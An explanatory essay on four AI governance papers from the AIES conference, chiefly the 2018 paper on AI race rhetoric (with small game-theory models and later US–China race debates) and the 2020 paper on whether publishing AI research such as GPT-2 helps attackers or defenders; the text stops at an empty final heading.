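# Long-term AI governance papers at the AIES conference, 2018–2020

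## The conference, the institutes and the papers

The AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society (AIES) is a yearly academic meeting on the moral and social questions that artificial intelligence raises. Between 2018 and 2020, researchers from a few institutes in Oxford and Cambridge published a small number of papers there on how governments, firms and scientists should handle AI. The institutes became known for studying threats to humanity's survival, but the papers are mostly about other subjects. The four best known cover talk of an "AI race", the publication of research that attackers could misuse, a pledge by firms to give away extreme profits, and American public opinion.

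### A new conference for short papers

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) and the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) started AIES. They gave their reasons in September 2017 in the launch notice, ACM SIGAI's *New Conference* (2017). AI was spreading through daily life, raising worries about biased data, regulation, lost jobs and value alignment, which means getting AI systems to act in line with human values. The organisers thought that no single discipline could deal with these worries, so they invited philosophers, lawyers, economists, psychologists and historians as well as computer scientists.

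The first meeting took place in New Orleans on 1–3 February 2018, just before AAAI's main conference, and sold out with more than 300 people. Benjamin Kuipers and Nicholas Mattei, who both presented work there, reviewed it for the newsletter AI Matters (2018). They found the meeting inspiring but the papers "all over the place", often with little connection to one another. Given that range, a paper on an international AI race would not have seemed especially unusual.

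The first AIES call for papers, for the 2018 conference, listed twelve topics, including "Human-level AI" and "Controlling AI" alongside fairness, law and the workforce. Researchers worried about very capable future systems could therefore submit work on them openly, at least as far as the call was concerned. The list in AIES's *Call for Papers* for the 2020 meeting was about twice as long. It omitted human-level AI but included control, safety, security, geopolitics and "speculative future AI design". Neither list mentioned catastrophe or extinction.

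In computer science, a conference paper is usually the main publication, reviewed by referees and printed in a permanent volume of proceedings. Many other disciplines treat it as a talk that precedes the main publication. AIES had to accommodate both practices. Authors who wanted to submit their work to a journal later could publish a one-page abstract with a link to the full text. Everyone else had six pages, plus one for references.

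An AIES paper differs from an institute's report, which can be any length and doesn't need an outside referee's approval. It also differs from a journal article, which referees often send back for revision, sometimes more than once. For the 2020 conference, authors submitted papers by 4 November 2019 and received decisions by 4 December. Reviewers did not know who had written each paper. Authors could attach appendices of any length, but reviewers did not have to read them.

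The conference accepted 61 of 162 submissions in 2018, or 38 percent. In 2020 it accepted 71 of 211, about a third, with 34 as talks and 37 as posters, according to the preface to the *Proceedings of the 2020 AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society* (2020).

The conference is still running, with its ninth edition set for Malmö in October 2026. In the call for papers (*9th AAAI Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society*, 2026), the organisers allow ten pages and list "control, alignment, and scalable oversight" of AI systems in the same group of topics as fairness and bias.

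### Two institutes in Oxford, two in Cambridge

The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford in 2005, initially for three years. It brought together philosophers, mathematicians, economists and computer scientists to work on what its members called big-picture questions for civilisation. In *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, the journalist Tom Ough ranks it among the quirkiest and most ambitious academic institutes in the world.

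The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) closed on 16 April 2024. In the closing statement on its website, it blames "administrative headwinds" in Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy, to which it belonged. It says the faculty froze its fundraising and hiring from 2020 and decided in late 2023 not to renew the remaining contracts. This is the institute's own account, and the faculty's might differ. FHI also credits itself with a part in the early growth of existential risk, longtermism and AI governance as fields of study. Of the four AIES papers, only the one on extreme profits is on its list of key publications.

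The political scientist Allan Dafoe founded the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) within FHI in 2018, out of two earlier groups, one at Yale from 2016 and one at Oxford from 2017. In 2021 Dafoe took a senior post at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. Oxford told the centre that he could not hold both jobs and that its status at the university depended on his, so GovAI became an independent non-profit. Its staff wrote in the announcement that they had already been considering a non-profit to support "the longtermist AI governance community", which suggests that they saw their own circle as longtermist.

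Ben Garfinkel, a co-author of the paper on extreme profits, now leads GovAI. The centre says its main concern today is the threats that general-purpose AI systems may pose to security, including more extreme threats in the future, though it still supports work on unemployment, inequality and privacy. In GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), the staff recall starting from the premise, "speculative at the time", that AI would probably transform the world within decades.

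The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge works on dangers that could lead to human extinction or the collapse of civilisation, including AI, climate change, disease and war. Cambridge also has a related centre, the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence (LCFI). According to Trinity College's *Pioneering intelligent futures*, LCFI started with £10 million from the Leverhulme Trust for a decade of work on the long-term impacts of AI. The philosopher Huw Price, who led it at the start, also co-chaired the first AIES.

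Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, then CSER's executive director, helped to develop the grant proposal. In an announcement on the website of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, he said that the new centre should build on CSER's work on the risks of high-level AI and "place those concerns in a broader context" that included responsible development and autonomous weapons. The AIES papers, which all came later, fit this description fairly well.

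Both Cambridge centres are still running and are now part of the university's Institute for Technology and Humanity, along with a third centre. According to the institute's *People* page, Sonja Amadae directs CSER and Rachel Adams directs LCFI.

### Long-termism, catastrophe and governance

Long-termism is the view that the effects of present choices on the far future matter greatly. If humanity survives for thousands of generations, nearly everyone today's decisions could affect has yet to be born, so survival becomes a priority. An existential risk threatens extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's prospects, while a catastrophic risk threatens harm to a large share of humanity, from which the survivors might eventually recover. In his final report on FHI, *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, Sandberg (2024) makes much the same distinction and gives nuclear war as an example of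 a catastrophic risk.

People can fear an AI catastrophe without being long-termists, since a disaster that killed a billion people would be terrible for those alive now. Long-termists also count all the later generations who would never exist. This can make even a small chance of extinction outweigh harms that are certain and already happening. Much of the friction between researchers on AI risk and researchers on present social harm comes from this weighting.

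Two further terms describe how an author presents a concern. A catastrophe pathway is a step-by-step account of how an AI system, or its use, would lead to a catastrophe. Governance framing means presenting the concern as a question about institutions, norms, incentives or public trust, without such an account.

Take the worry that rivalry between states will make military AI dangerous. As a pathway, it might go like this:

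- Two rival powers hurry to put AI into their missile-warning systems.
- One of them, afraid of coming second, cuts testing from two years to three months.
- The system enters service with a fault and mistakes an unusual satellite reading for a launch.
- Officers who have learned to trust it have ten minutes to decide. They fire, the other side fires back, and hundreds of millions of people die.

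*An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2018) treats AI safety as a governance problem. Roughly, it argues that competition gives developers a reason to skimp on safety, and discusses how researchers and governments could make cooperation more attractive. The abstract describes corner-cutting on safety and governance and a higher risk of conflict, then turns to what the research community can do.

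A sceptic can dispute any step in the pathway, for example by arguing that the officers would wait or that the second power would not retaliate. The governance version gives a sceptic less to dispute and leads directly to something a reader could do. But it doesn't show how bad the author thinks things could get, so two people may agree on the policy while one has a trade dispute in mind and the other a nuclear war.

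A paper can also name a catastrophe without describing how it would happen. Zhang and Dafoe (2019), in *U.S. Public Opinion on the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, asked Americans about 13 problems that AI might cause. One was an accident with AI in military or critical infrastructure uses that leads "10 percent or more of all humans to die". Respondents learned almost nothing about how the accident would cause these deaths. They rated how likely it was within ten years and, as a question of governance, how important it was for governments and technology companies to manage it carefully.

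### The four papers

Cave was executive director of LCFI and Ó hÉigeartaigh of CSER when they wrote their paper on the AI race, which won a best paper award at the first AIES (CSER, *Best Paper Award*, 2018). Dafoe co-authored the other three papers, all from the 2020 conference. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) asked whether openness about AI research makes misuse more or less likely. In *The Windfall Clause*, O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues (2019) proposed that AI firms promise now to donate much of any windfall, meaning profits so large that only transformative AI could produce them. Transformative AI is AI that changes the economy and society about as much as the industrial revolution did. AIES's *Accepted papers* lists the survey and the openness paper as talks and the windfall proposal as a poster.

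| AIES year | Authors | Institute | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh | LCFI and CSER | What are the dangers of an AI race, and of talking as if there were one? | Both could encourage corner-cutting on safety and raise the risk of conflict; other ways of describing AI development could foster cooperation. |
| 2020 | Shevlane and Dafoe | GovAI, FHI | Does publishing AI research help attackers or defenders more? | It varies by field, but openness probably brings less security in AI than in computer security. |
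| 2020 | O'Keefe and colleagues | GovAI, FHI | How could the gains from transformative AI reach everyone? | Firms commit in advance to donate a share of profits that rises as those profits grow relative to the world economy. |
| 2020 | Zhang and Dafoe | GovAI, FHI | Which AI problems do Americans want managed, and whom do they trust to do it? | They rate all 13 problems as important and have only low to moderate trust in the institutions that might manage them. |

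The papers in the table are about rivalry, publication, money and trust. None of them is about how likely AI is to destroy humanity or how to prevent that, which would probably surprise anyone who knew the institutes only by reputation. A specialist in law or public policy could work on any of the papers' questions without having an opinion on extinction.

Under the pledge that O'Keefe and colleagues propose, a firm would give up a fifth or more of each additional dollar of profit only once its profits passed 1 percent of world economic output. The proposal therefore depends on the belief that AI may become enormously powerful, and a reader who thinks AI will never earn anyone that much has little reason to want such a pledge. Yet the harms it is meant to soften are unemployment, inequality and political unrest, all familiar subjects for the conference. Shevlane and Dafoe limit their subject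 too, dealing with deliberate misuse and setting aside what they call structural risks, such as military instability.

The page limit must have had some effect. Shevlane and Dafoe filled their seven pages and left unsafe or careless uses of AI to an appendix. But dblp's *AIES 2018*, a contents list of the first proceedings, gives the race paper five pages, and dblp's *AIES 2020* gives the windfall paper five. Both papers seem to have had room to add a paragraph on how things might end in disaster.

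## How talk of an AI race could make AI more dangerous

Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh dated their paper 15 November 2017. That year, politicians had started to talk about AI roughly as they talk about weapons. China's State Council had published a plan to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. On 1 September, Vladimir Putin told a million Russian schoolchildren in a televised address that whoever led in AI would "become the ruler of the world". Elon Musk then tweeted that competition between nations for AI superiority was the most likely cause of a third world war. CNAS's *Putin and Musk are right* (2017), a commentary from an American defence think tank, quotes both men and adds that security officials in the United States and China increasingly shared Putin's view.

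In the same speech, Putin also called it "strongly undesirable" for anyone to gain a monopoly on AI and promised that Russia would share its know-how with the whole world (Fortune, 2017). Whether or not the promise was sincere, people remembered the threatening part. CNAS's *Killer Apps* (2019) opens with it, even though the article argues that the arms race story is mistaken and creates risks of its own.

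Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh say in their abstract that talk of an AI race reflected real changes, with companies competing for a small pool of talented researchers and states announcing ambitious goals. They wanted to know what harm the talk and a race itself could do.

### The argument of 2018

The two authors presented the paper in New Orleans on 2 February 2018, in a session on AI and governance. Abel (2018), in *AAAI 2018 Notes*, wrote down the talk as he heard it, with the dangers in three groups:

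- Rhetoric alone. Even if nobody is racing, talk of a race gets in the way of the broad debate and consultation that AI needs. It can also start a real race.
- Rhetoric and a race. Developers cut corners on safety, and real conflict becomes more likely.
- A race that somebody wins. The winner holds a great deal of power and may abuse it, or others may fight over it.

The grouping is useful because the remedies differ. A change in how people talk might be enough if nobody is racing yet, but it may come too late once two sides are. A race that somebody wins is dangerous even if every developer tests its systems perfectly, because the winning state would still have the power that came with winning.

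The link between talk and accidents needs more steps than Abel's notes contain. Spelled out, it probably goes like this:

1. A politician or executive says that a rival is racing.
2. The people who run a country's or a company's AI programme come to think it likelier that the rival will skip precautions.
3. Caution now looks more expensive, because a careful developer expects to come second.
4. They shorten the testing.
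5. The rival notices and does the same.

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman at FHI had already published a mathematical model in 2016 in which teams racing to build AI skimp on safety in order to finish first. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh added an earlier step, in which public talk of a race can start one.

They suggested describing AI instead in terms of the global good, cooperation on safety-critical systems, and responsible development as a way to earn public trust. If many people share AI's power and benefits, they argued, it matters less who develops it first. This argument suited a conference on present-day ethics, and in 2019 they argued elsewhere that researchers working on near-term and long-term concerns had common ground.

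The role they gave to researchers is more debatable. They argued that talking about how powerful AI will be might be an information hazard, which is true information that could do harm if it spreads. In this case, it could make governments want the technology more. They therefore wanted researchers to promote positive narratives and lobby policymakers to adopt them. Cave seems to have doubted that policy is usually based on evidence. When a question about regulation came up after the talks, he said that evidence-driven policy "would be a wonderful idea", borrowing Gandhi's supposed remark about Western civilisation.

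A sceptic could object that a scientist's job is to say what is true. If two countries are racing, calling their work a joint project for humanity would be public relations, and officials who saw through it would trust researchers less. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh could reply that in 2017 neither description was simply true or false, because governments were still deciding what to do and a description could affect their decision.

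Later writers took up the idea but did not always keep the distinctions. *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019), a review of ethics guidelines that cites the paper, merges the first two groups of dangers by saying that the race makes safety precautions less likely "whether a mere narrative or a harsh reality". *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) separates them, arguing that there is no AI arms race but that militaries that believe in one may cut corners on testing and put unsafe systems into service. Zhang and Dafoe included a US-China arms race among the problems they asked the American public about.

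### A game in which suspicion is enough

The middle of the chain is easier to check with a small game in which two developers compete for a prize worth 20. A careful developer works slowly and never has an accident, while one that races works fast but has a 60 percent chance of an accident that wipes out its winnings.

Two careful developers finish together and get 10 each. If only one races, it takes the whole prize and keeps it 40 percent of the time, which is worth 8 on average, and the careful one gets nothing. If both race they split the prize, and each keeps its half 40 percent of the time, which is worth 4. The first developer's pay-offs are therefore:

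| | Rival is careful | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Be careful | 10 | 0 |
| Race | 8 | 4 |

A developer does best to be careful if its rival is careful and to race if its rival races. Suppose the first developer thinks that its rival will race with probability *p*. Caution then has an expected payoff of 10(1 − *p*), and racing has an expected payoff of 8(1 − *p*) + 4*p*. The two are equal when *p* is one third.

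Suppose a government thinks there is a 20 percent chance that its rival is racing. Caution has an expected payoff of 8 and racing 7.2, so it stays careful. A year of alarming speeches then raises its estimate to 50 percent. The expected payoffs are now 5 for caution and 6 for racing, so it races. The rival had not changed its plans, but now that it can see the government racing, its best reply is to race too, and both end up with 4 instead of the 10 they could have had.

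The result depends on the accident risk, *q*. With the same prize, a developer should stay careful as long as *p* is below 2 − 1/*q*. This limit is one third at *q* = 0.6, as above, and three quarters at *q* = 0.8, so a developer that sees a high accident risk should stay careful even if it thinks its rival will probably race. Once *q* falls below 0.5, the limit is negative and racing is the better choice whatever the rival does. Speeches about the rival then make no difference, because everyone would race anyway.

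So two people who disagree about race talk may actually disagree about the risk of accidents. The game also suggests that, besides promoting positive narratives, researchers could persuade developers that the accident risk is high, if it is. That would help even if the developers still distrusted each other.

### When regulation helps

At AIES a year later, Han, Pereira and Lenaerts (2019) cited Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh in *Modelling and Influencing the AI Bidding War* and complained that hardly anyone had modelled a race rigorously. They sketched a race of many rounds, in which each team chooses in each round whether to follow safety precautions. Some teams always follow them, some never do, and others start out safe and then copy whatever their opponent did last.

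Reciprocity usually fails in this race when the prize is large, although it is enough to keep people cooperating in many repeated games. The reciprocating team starts out careful, loses ground in the first round and never catches up. An offer to be careful as long as the other side is may therefore not hold, and Han and colleagues concluded that someone has to control the speed of development directly.

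The full model followed the same year in *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019). In it, *W* is the number of rounds a safe team needs to finish, and *B* is the final prize. Unsafe teams move *s* times as fast and save the cost of precautions, but if they are unsafe throughout, they lose everything with probability *q*. The players in a virtual population of 100 then tend to copy whichever strategy earns most.

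In a short race the final prize dwarfs whatever teams earn along the way, which keeps the algebra simple. Two safe teams each earn *B*/2*W* per round on average. Two unsafe teams each earn *s* times as much, but only with probability 1 − *q*. The teams are therefore better off if all of them are safe when

*q* > 1 − 1/*s*.

That condition says what would be good for the teams together. To predict what they will do, Han and colleagues ask which strategy earns more against an opponent that is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. A safe team earns *B*/2*W* against another safe team and almost nothing against an unsafe one. An unsafe team earns (1 − *q*)*sB*/*W* against a safe team and half of that against its own kind. Safe behaviour wins out only when

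*q* > 1 − 1/(3*s*).

With unsafe teams moving one and a half times as fast, the limits are 33 and 78 percent:

| Risk of disaster for an unsafe team | Better for the teams overall | What the teams end up doing | Effect of enforcing safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 78% | Safe | Safe | None needed |
| 33% to 78% | Safe | Unsafe | Helps |
| Below 33% | Unsafe | Unsafe | Gives up benefits |

In the small game above, racing brings no gain in overall speed (*s* = 1). The middle band then runs from zero to 67 percent, so the game's 60 percent accident risk falls within it. With more than two teams, the middle band grows and the top one disappears, because somebody in a large group is likely to be reckless and win. In a very long race, where the prize is remote, safe strategies do well without help. For such races, Han and colleagues find cases in which a regulator should encourage risk-taking,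 because the benefits lost through too much caution outweigh the harm it prevents.

I would not apply the bottom row to catastrophic risk.

The calculation behind the table counts only the teams' pay-offs. Han and colleagues also tried sharing the damage among all the racers, with much the same result for short races, but they still left out people outside the race. A 30 percent chance of disaster may be acceptable if disaster means a failed product, but nobody should accept that risk for a gain in speed if it means the deaths that CSER studies. A regulator therefore has to know what kind of accident is at stake before using the table, and a paper that doesn't describe how a catastrophe would happen can't provide that information.

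The model also leaves out rhetoric, which Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh cared about most, and has its players respond only to one another's success. Han and colleagues say that rhetoric might strongly influence a race, but they leave it to future work.

Later evidence fits one step in this argument, the idea that people drop precautions when a rival seems to be pulling ahead. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that players' choices between safe and unsafe development depended on what the opponent did, who was ahead and how the first round went. But the researchers found these patterns in exploratory analyses that they had not registered in advance. The experiment also did not isolate the effect of talk about a race, because every player faced a real rival and the researchers did not vary how the race was described.

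*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 sessions, run over four years, of a game about possible AI futures. It too reports that races were destabilising and that cooperation mattered a lot for avoiding catastrophe. Its evidence is the experience of the people who ran the sessions, so it deserves less weight than an experiment.

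### Who told Washington about the race

In 2025 Ó hÉigeartaigh went further, calling the story that the United States and China are racing to dominate the world through AI "a fiction" in its origins and, in important respects, still one today (quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, 2025). He argues that a race needs at least two participants, and he finds the stronger versions of the story almost only in the West. Many of its promoters stand to gain from investment or looser rules. He says the race that does exist is mostly between American companies trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can handle a very broad range of intellectual tasks.

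Using the terms from 2018, he puts the two countries under "rhetoric alone" and the companies under "rhetoric and a race". His claim is therefore narrower than the word "fiction" suggests. It offers little reassurance to someone who fears that competition will make AI unsafe, because the companies in California are still racing each other.

Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* has the most detailed account of how companies spread the story. One of Ó hÉigeartaigh's co-authors wrote it, largely from their joint research, so it is an extension of his argument and gives it no independent support. Its examples include:

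- In 2017 Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in public money to keep up. One official later decided that this was a sales pitch.
- In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that limits on innovation in areas such as facial recognition would leave America behind Chinese firms. He was there because of a privacy scandal.
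- In 2024 a website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that California's SB 1047, a bill to require safety testing of powerful models, would let China take the lead.
- In 2025 OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its comments on the Trump administration's AI plan, and invoked it for every policy it wanted.

The idea of a race also influenced US policy. In October 2022 the Biden administration restricted China's access to advanced chips, partly because some officials believed that the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage. Transformer, relying on a report in Wired, names several people behind the policy, including Jason Matheny, who had researched existential risk at FHI. So fear of catastrophic AI led some people in or near this circle to warn against race talk and others to help make a policy aimed at winning the race. Transformer discloses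 that its main funder also supported two of the organisations that shaped the policy.

Donald Trump's administration kept talking about an AI race but reversed much of Joe Biden's AI policy. On his first day back in office, Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI, which had required developers of the most powerful models to report safety test results to the government. His adviser David Sacks said the order had hamstrung American companies with no regard for whether China would do the same. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes similar arguments, including Senator Ted Cruz's advice to "outrace them in innovation, not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations". The revocation is probably the best evidence that talk of a race could make AI more dangerous, since officials removed a safety rule and gave the race as a reason.

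It is harder to say whether China is racing. According to Transformer, China's main national AI strategy does not mention AGI or superintelligence and focuses on spreading AI through industry. The government has not pooled the country's computing power, which a serious state project would need. But the heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI.

In testimony to a House committee in April 2026, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution said that Alibaba planned to invest over $53 billion in AI across three years, while four American companies planned to spend $650 billion in 2026 alone. Chan partly blames American chip controls for this gap, so China's lower spending is weak evidence that it doesn't want to win.

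Cambridge researchers were still making the 2018 argument eight years later. Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging* reports on essays from the university's AI & Geopolitics Project. The contributors argue, without testing the claim, that whether the race framing is accurate matters less than its potential to become self-fulfilling.

The diplomacy of autumn 2026 comes closer to testing whether race talk undermines international cooperation. Transformer had warned earlier in the year that it was doing so, while noting a report that the US and China were considering official talks on AI. In September, Axios reported that the two governments had agreed to hold a dialogue and open a channel for AI incidents. Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November, and Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails". According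 to Voice of America, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, though no written statement from the talks included this.

After years of race talk, the two governments could still negotiate agreements. That counts against the claim that such talk makes cooperation impossible. It hardly counts against the weaker claim that the talk delays agreements and leaves them with less substance, because these agreements came late and have so far had little substance.

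### The case for racing

People who want America to race can accept the small game above but dispute its numbers, first by arguing that *p* is close to 1. The National Institute for Public Policy (NIPP 2026) argues that American companies would more or less obey an AI treaty because American courts would enforce it, while the Chinese Communist Party would make sure nobody in China did. It compares this to Germany's conduct under the Treaty of Versailles and the Soviet Union's under nuclear arms control. Since China is behind in the most important models and chips, slowing everyone else down would also help it catch up. If all this is right, America gets 0 from caution and 4 from racing, so it should race.

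They can also say that coming second is far worse than getting nothing. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) collects statements of this view, though it rejects the conclusion. Altman and Dario Amodei of Anthropic have both said that a more democratic world depends on democracies building AGI first. In 2024, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended an AGI programme like the Manhattan Project. If the table gives −20 to a careful developer whose rival races, caution is no longer the better choice once *p* passes one in thirteen, or about 8 percent.

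This is a serious problem for anyone who hopes to help by speaking more carefully. China has published its ambitions, and no government's suspicion of a rival will fall below 8 percent because some researchers chose kinder words. Officials may not take their beliefs from public debate either. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* quotes an Axios report that, whatever Biden's senior people said in public, every private conversation came back to beating China.

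Many people with no commercial interest in AI think the rivalry is real. Niall Ferguson, in a paper for the Hoover Institution (2026), sees two barely controlled races, one among a handful of companies and one between the superpowers. He writes that Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, and other leading computer scientists consider this the worst case. *The Great AI Game*, from oiip, an Austrian institute of international affairs, calls AI "genuinely first-past-the-post" for the United States and China, but not for anyone else.

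There is even an argument that moving faster is safer. Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) considers whether the greatest danger lies in the race or in the ambiguous period before AGI arrives, when nobody knows who is ahead or what the other side can do. If it lies in the ambiguous period, going slower would prolong the danger.

The argument about speed seems the weakest of these. *International Races for Risky Technologies* (2022) cites work by Geist and Lohn, who think the riskiest time comes just after AI makes a new military capability possible, before its users understand its errors. Hurrying through the ambiguous period means deploying more systems at that stage.

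The argument about coming second is better, but it assumes that a lead lasts. Lawfare, a publication on national security law, doubts that it would, at least in the economy, because AI products have few of the network effects that let a first mover keep its market. Graylin, in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, accepts that the competition is real but questions whether it has a finish line that gives the winner a permanent advantage. If there is none, the −20 for coming second and the prize for winning are both much too large. The answer depends on what very capable AI would let its owner do and how long others would take to copy it, so nobody can settle the question by looking at China's plans.

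The 8 percent limit also applies to both sides. A Chinese official who reads in America's AI plan that it is "imperative" to win the race has reason to put the chance that America is racing far above 8 percent. Anyone convinced by the case for racing should expect Beijing to be convinced too, and both sides to race and take the accident risk. An article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2022) recommends that policymakers first check whether a build-up fits the threat they face, and notes that fears of falling behind in nuclear weapons were sometimes overblown and expensive.

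### Cause or symptom

Most of the events above fit two explanations. In the first, talk of a race makes people believe in it, and the belief makes them less careful. In the second, companies and governments already want to go fast, for money or security, and talk about a race because it sounds better than the real reason. If the second explanation is right, changing how people talk about AI development would make very little difference.

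With SB 1047, it is hard to separate the effect of race talk from other causes. Opponents said the bill would help China, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. But AI companies had an obvious interest in avoiding its costs, and Newsom's main stated objection was that it singled out models by size and cost, regardless of how people used them. The same problem applies, to a lesser degree, to the revocation of Biden's order. Trump's allies generally wanted less regulation, and they might have dropped the order even if China had no AI industry.

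The atomic bomb doesn't fit either story well. Scientists urged the American government to act because they feared a German bomb, and that fear set off a crash programme even though Germany turned out to be far behind. But the fear spread through private letters and secret committees, and public rhetoric played almost no part. The work continued after Allied investigators found in late 1944 that there was no German bomb.

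Several kinds of evidence would help more than another example of a politician saying "race":

- An experiment in which everyone plays the same game with the same prize and the same rival, but half the players first read that the rival is determined to win. If they take more risks, talk is a cause, at least among players in a laboratory.
- Internal records from AI companies. If managers shorten testing in the weeks after a competitor's release, and not after speeches about China, the commercial race explains more than the geopolitical one.
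- Chinese policy documents from before and after loud American statements. Transformer has one anecdote of this kind: at a conference in Shanghai in 2025, a Chinese participant said that the opening line of America's AI plan had made life very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. Drafts of rules that officials weakened or dropped at that point would be much stronger evidence.
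- Cases where the talk changes and the incentives stay put. The autumn 2026 agreements may provide one. If the two governments now speak more gently about each other while companies compete as hard as before, researchers can check whether testing before release gets any longer.

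## When publishing AI research helps attackers more than defenders

In February 2019 OpenAI announced a language model called GPT-2 but declined to release it in full, although AI researchers usually put their code and trained models online for anyone to download. GPT-2 had learned from 8 million web pages to predict the next word, and given a line or two of text it could continue for a page in fairly coherent English. OpenAI explained in *Better language models and their implications* (2019) that it was withholding the full model because people might use it to write misleading news, spam and abusive posts in bulk.

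The decision annoyed many researchers. Shevlane and Dafoe followed the argument, interviewed some of the people involved, and presented their paper at AIES a year later. They examined whether publishing a piece of knowledge helps people who would misuse it more than people who would protect against misuse, which they called the offense-defense balance of knowledge.

### The GPT-2 dispute

A trained model is a file of numbers, called weights, and anyone who has the file can run the model. OpenAI trained GPT-2 in four sizes and at first released only the smallest. It released a larger one in May, another by August, and the full version, with 1.5 billion weights, in November. OpenAI called this staged release and intended it to let people study each version before a stronger one came out.

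Shevlane's doctoral thesis, *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, draws on interviews to describe how OpenAI's staff approached the publication of GPT-2. They saw it partly as a rehearsal for the far more capable models they expected. They thought the field would not be ready for those models unless publishing habits started to change while the stakes were still low. They were also in a hurry, because Google had just listed "generating realistic, long articles" among the exciting uses of a similar method.

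Other people soon built models of their own:

- Grover, May 2019. A team from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI built a model specifically to write fake news, so that researchers could learn to detect it. They published the training code and gave the largest version to researchers who asked for it.
- Connor Leahy, June. Leahy, an undergraduate in Germany, announced that he had copied GPT-2 and would publish his version unless someone changed his mind. It later turned out to be much weaker than the original.
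- OpenGPT-2, August. Two master's students at Brown University published a full-sized copy. Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues, in *OpenGPT-2*, put the cost of the computing at about $50,000 and stressed that the students had no experience of language modelling.
- CTRL, September. Salesforce published a slightly larger model that was easier to steer towards a chosen style or subject.

Leahy and the Brown students both used free computing from Google. One of the students told Shevlane that Google had a commercial reason to provide it, since the company wanted researchers to train such models on its own chips. Google, a much larger company than OpenAI, was in effect funding copies of models whose spread OpenAI was trying to slow.

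Shevlane calls staged release a partial success. Attackers had to wait about four to seven months longer to download a model as good as the full GPT-2. According to *How to Share Dangerous AI*, OpenAI knew of five other groups that had copied the complete model, and some of them also released theirs in stages. When OpenAI published the largest version, it reported no strong evidence of misuse but admitted that it could not know of every threat. The lack of evidence could mean that the caution was unnecessary, or that the smaller versions were not yet worth an attacker's trouble.

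### Arguments borrowed from computer security

A security researcher who finds a flaw in a program usually warns the maker privately, allows time for a fix (a "patch"), and then tells the public. People in the field call this responsible disclosure, and OpenAI described its GPT-2 release as an experiment in it.

Critics of OpenAI's delay in releasing GPT-2 also took their arguments from computer security. Rowan Zellers, who led the work on Grover, wrote in The Gradient's *Why We Released Grover* that defenders have to study the attacks an adversary might use, as security researchers do. He added that a serious adversary could easily afford the $35,000 it cost to train his largest model. Aaron Gokaslan and his colleagues said they published their copy of GPT-2 partly because the model was easy to copy. Gokaslan also told Shevlane and Dafoe that security researchers often wait only about a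 month before publishing, so OpenAI's delay was far too long. Richard Socher, the chief scientist at Salesforce, at first criticised OpenAI because he thought these models weren't dangerous. When his own team published one, he said that they were dangerous and that this was a reason for more openness.

GPT-2 fits the comparison with software vulnerabilities poorly, because there was no software maker to warn. OpenAI could hold back the weights for nine months, but nobody could use that time to write a patch that would stop readers being fooled by fake news. The nearest thing to a patch was software that recognises machine-written text. OpenAI built a detector that caught about 95 percent of GPT-2's output, but considered it too inaccurate to rely on alone.

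### What decides the balance

Shevlane and Dafoe start with the attackers. How much a publication helps them depends on two factors:

- Counterfactual possession, which means having the knowledge even if nobody had published it. An attacker might discover it independently or get it from other attackers. The likelier this is, the less the publication adds.
- The capacity to absorb and apply the research. Attackers have to come across it, understand it and have whatever else they need to use it. They can sometimes turn defensive research around, for instance by studying a detector to learn how to avoid it.

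Both factors apply to defenders too. A publication can give them an idea they would not have had, or it can alert them to a danger. The alert is worth a lot if the weakness is one of thousands that nobody has noticed, and very little if there is one obvious way to misuse the technology and everyone knows it. Three more factors then decide whether defenders can do anything:

- Resources for finding a solution. How many more people will work on the problem once they hear about it?
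- Whether a solution exists. A small change may remove the weakness, or the weakness may be part of how the whole system works. Some attacks are so powerful that no defence is adequate.
- The cost of spreading the solution. The owner of a website can change its code centrally. Other solutions need millions of people to do something differently.

Whether publishing research helps attackers more than defenders varies a great deal between fields. In 2003 a computer security researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from any ordinary key to one of its rooms. Locksmiths called him irresponsible, with some justification, because the only complete remedy was to replace the locks in each building by hand. Publication favours attackers even more in nuclear engineering, where a blueprint for a uranium-enrichment centrifuge helps a country build a bomb but doesn't help its neighbour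 build a better bunker.

Shevlane and Dafoe think AI is less favourable to defenders than ordinary software. AI does things that normally take human intelligence, such as talking and writing, so people who misuse it often exploit social habits, which are hard to change. They tentatively conclude that publishing AI research makes security worse in "a significant fraction of cases", and more often than publishing does in computer security.

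### Who gains most from a publication

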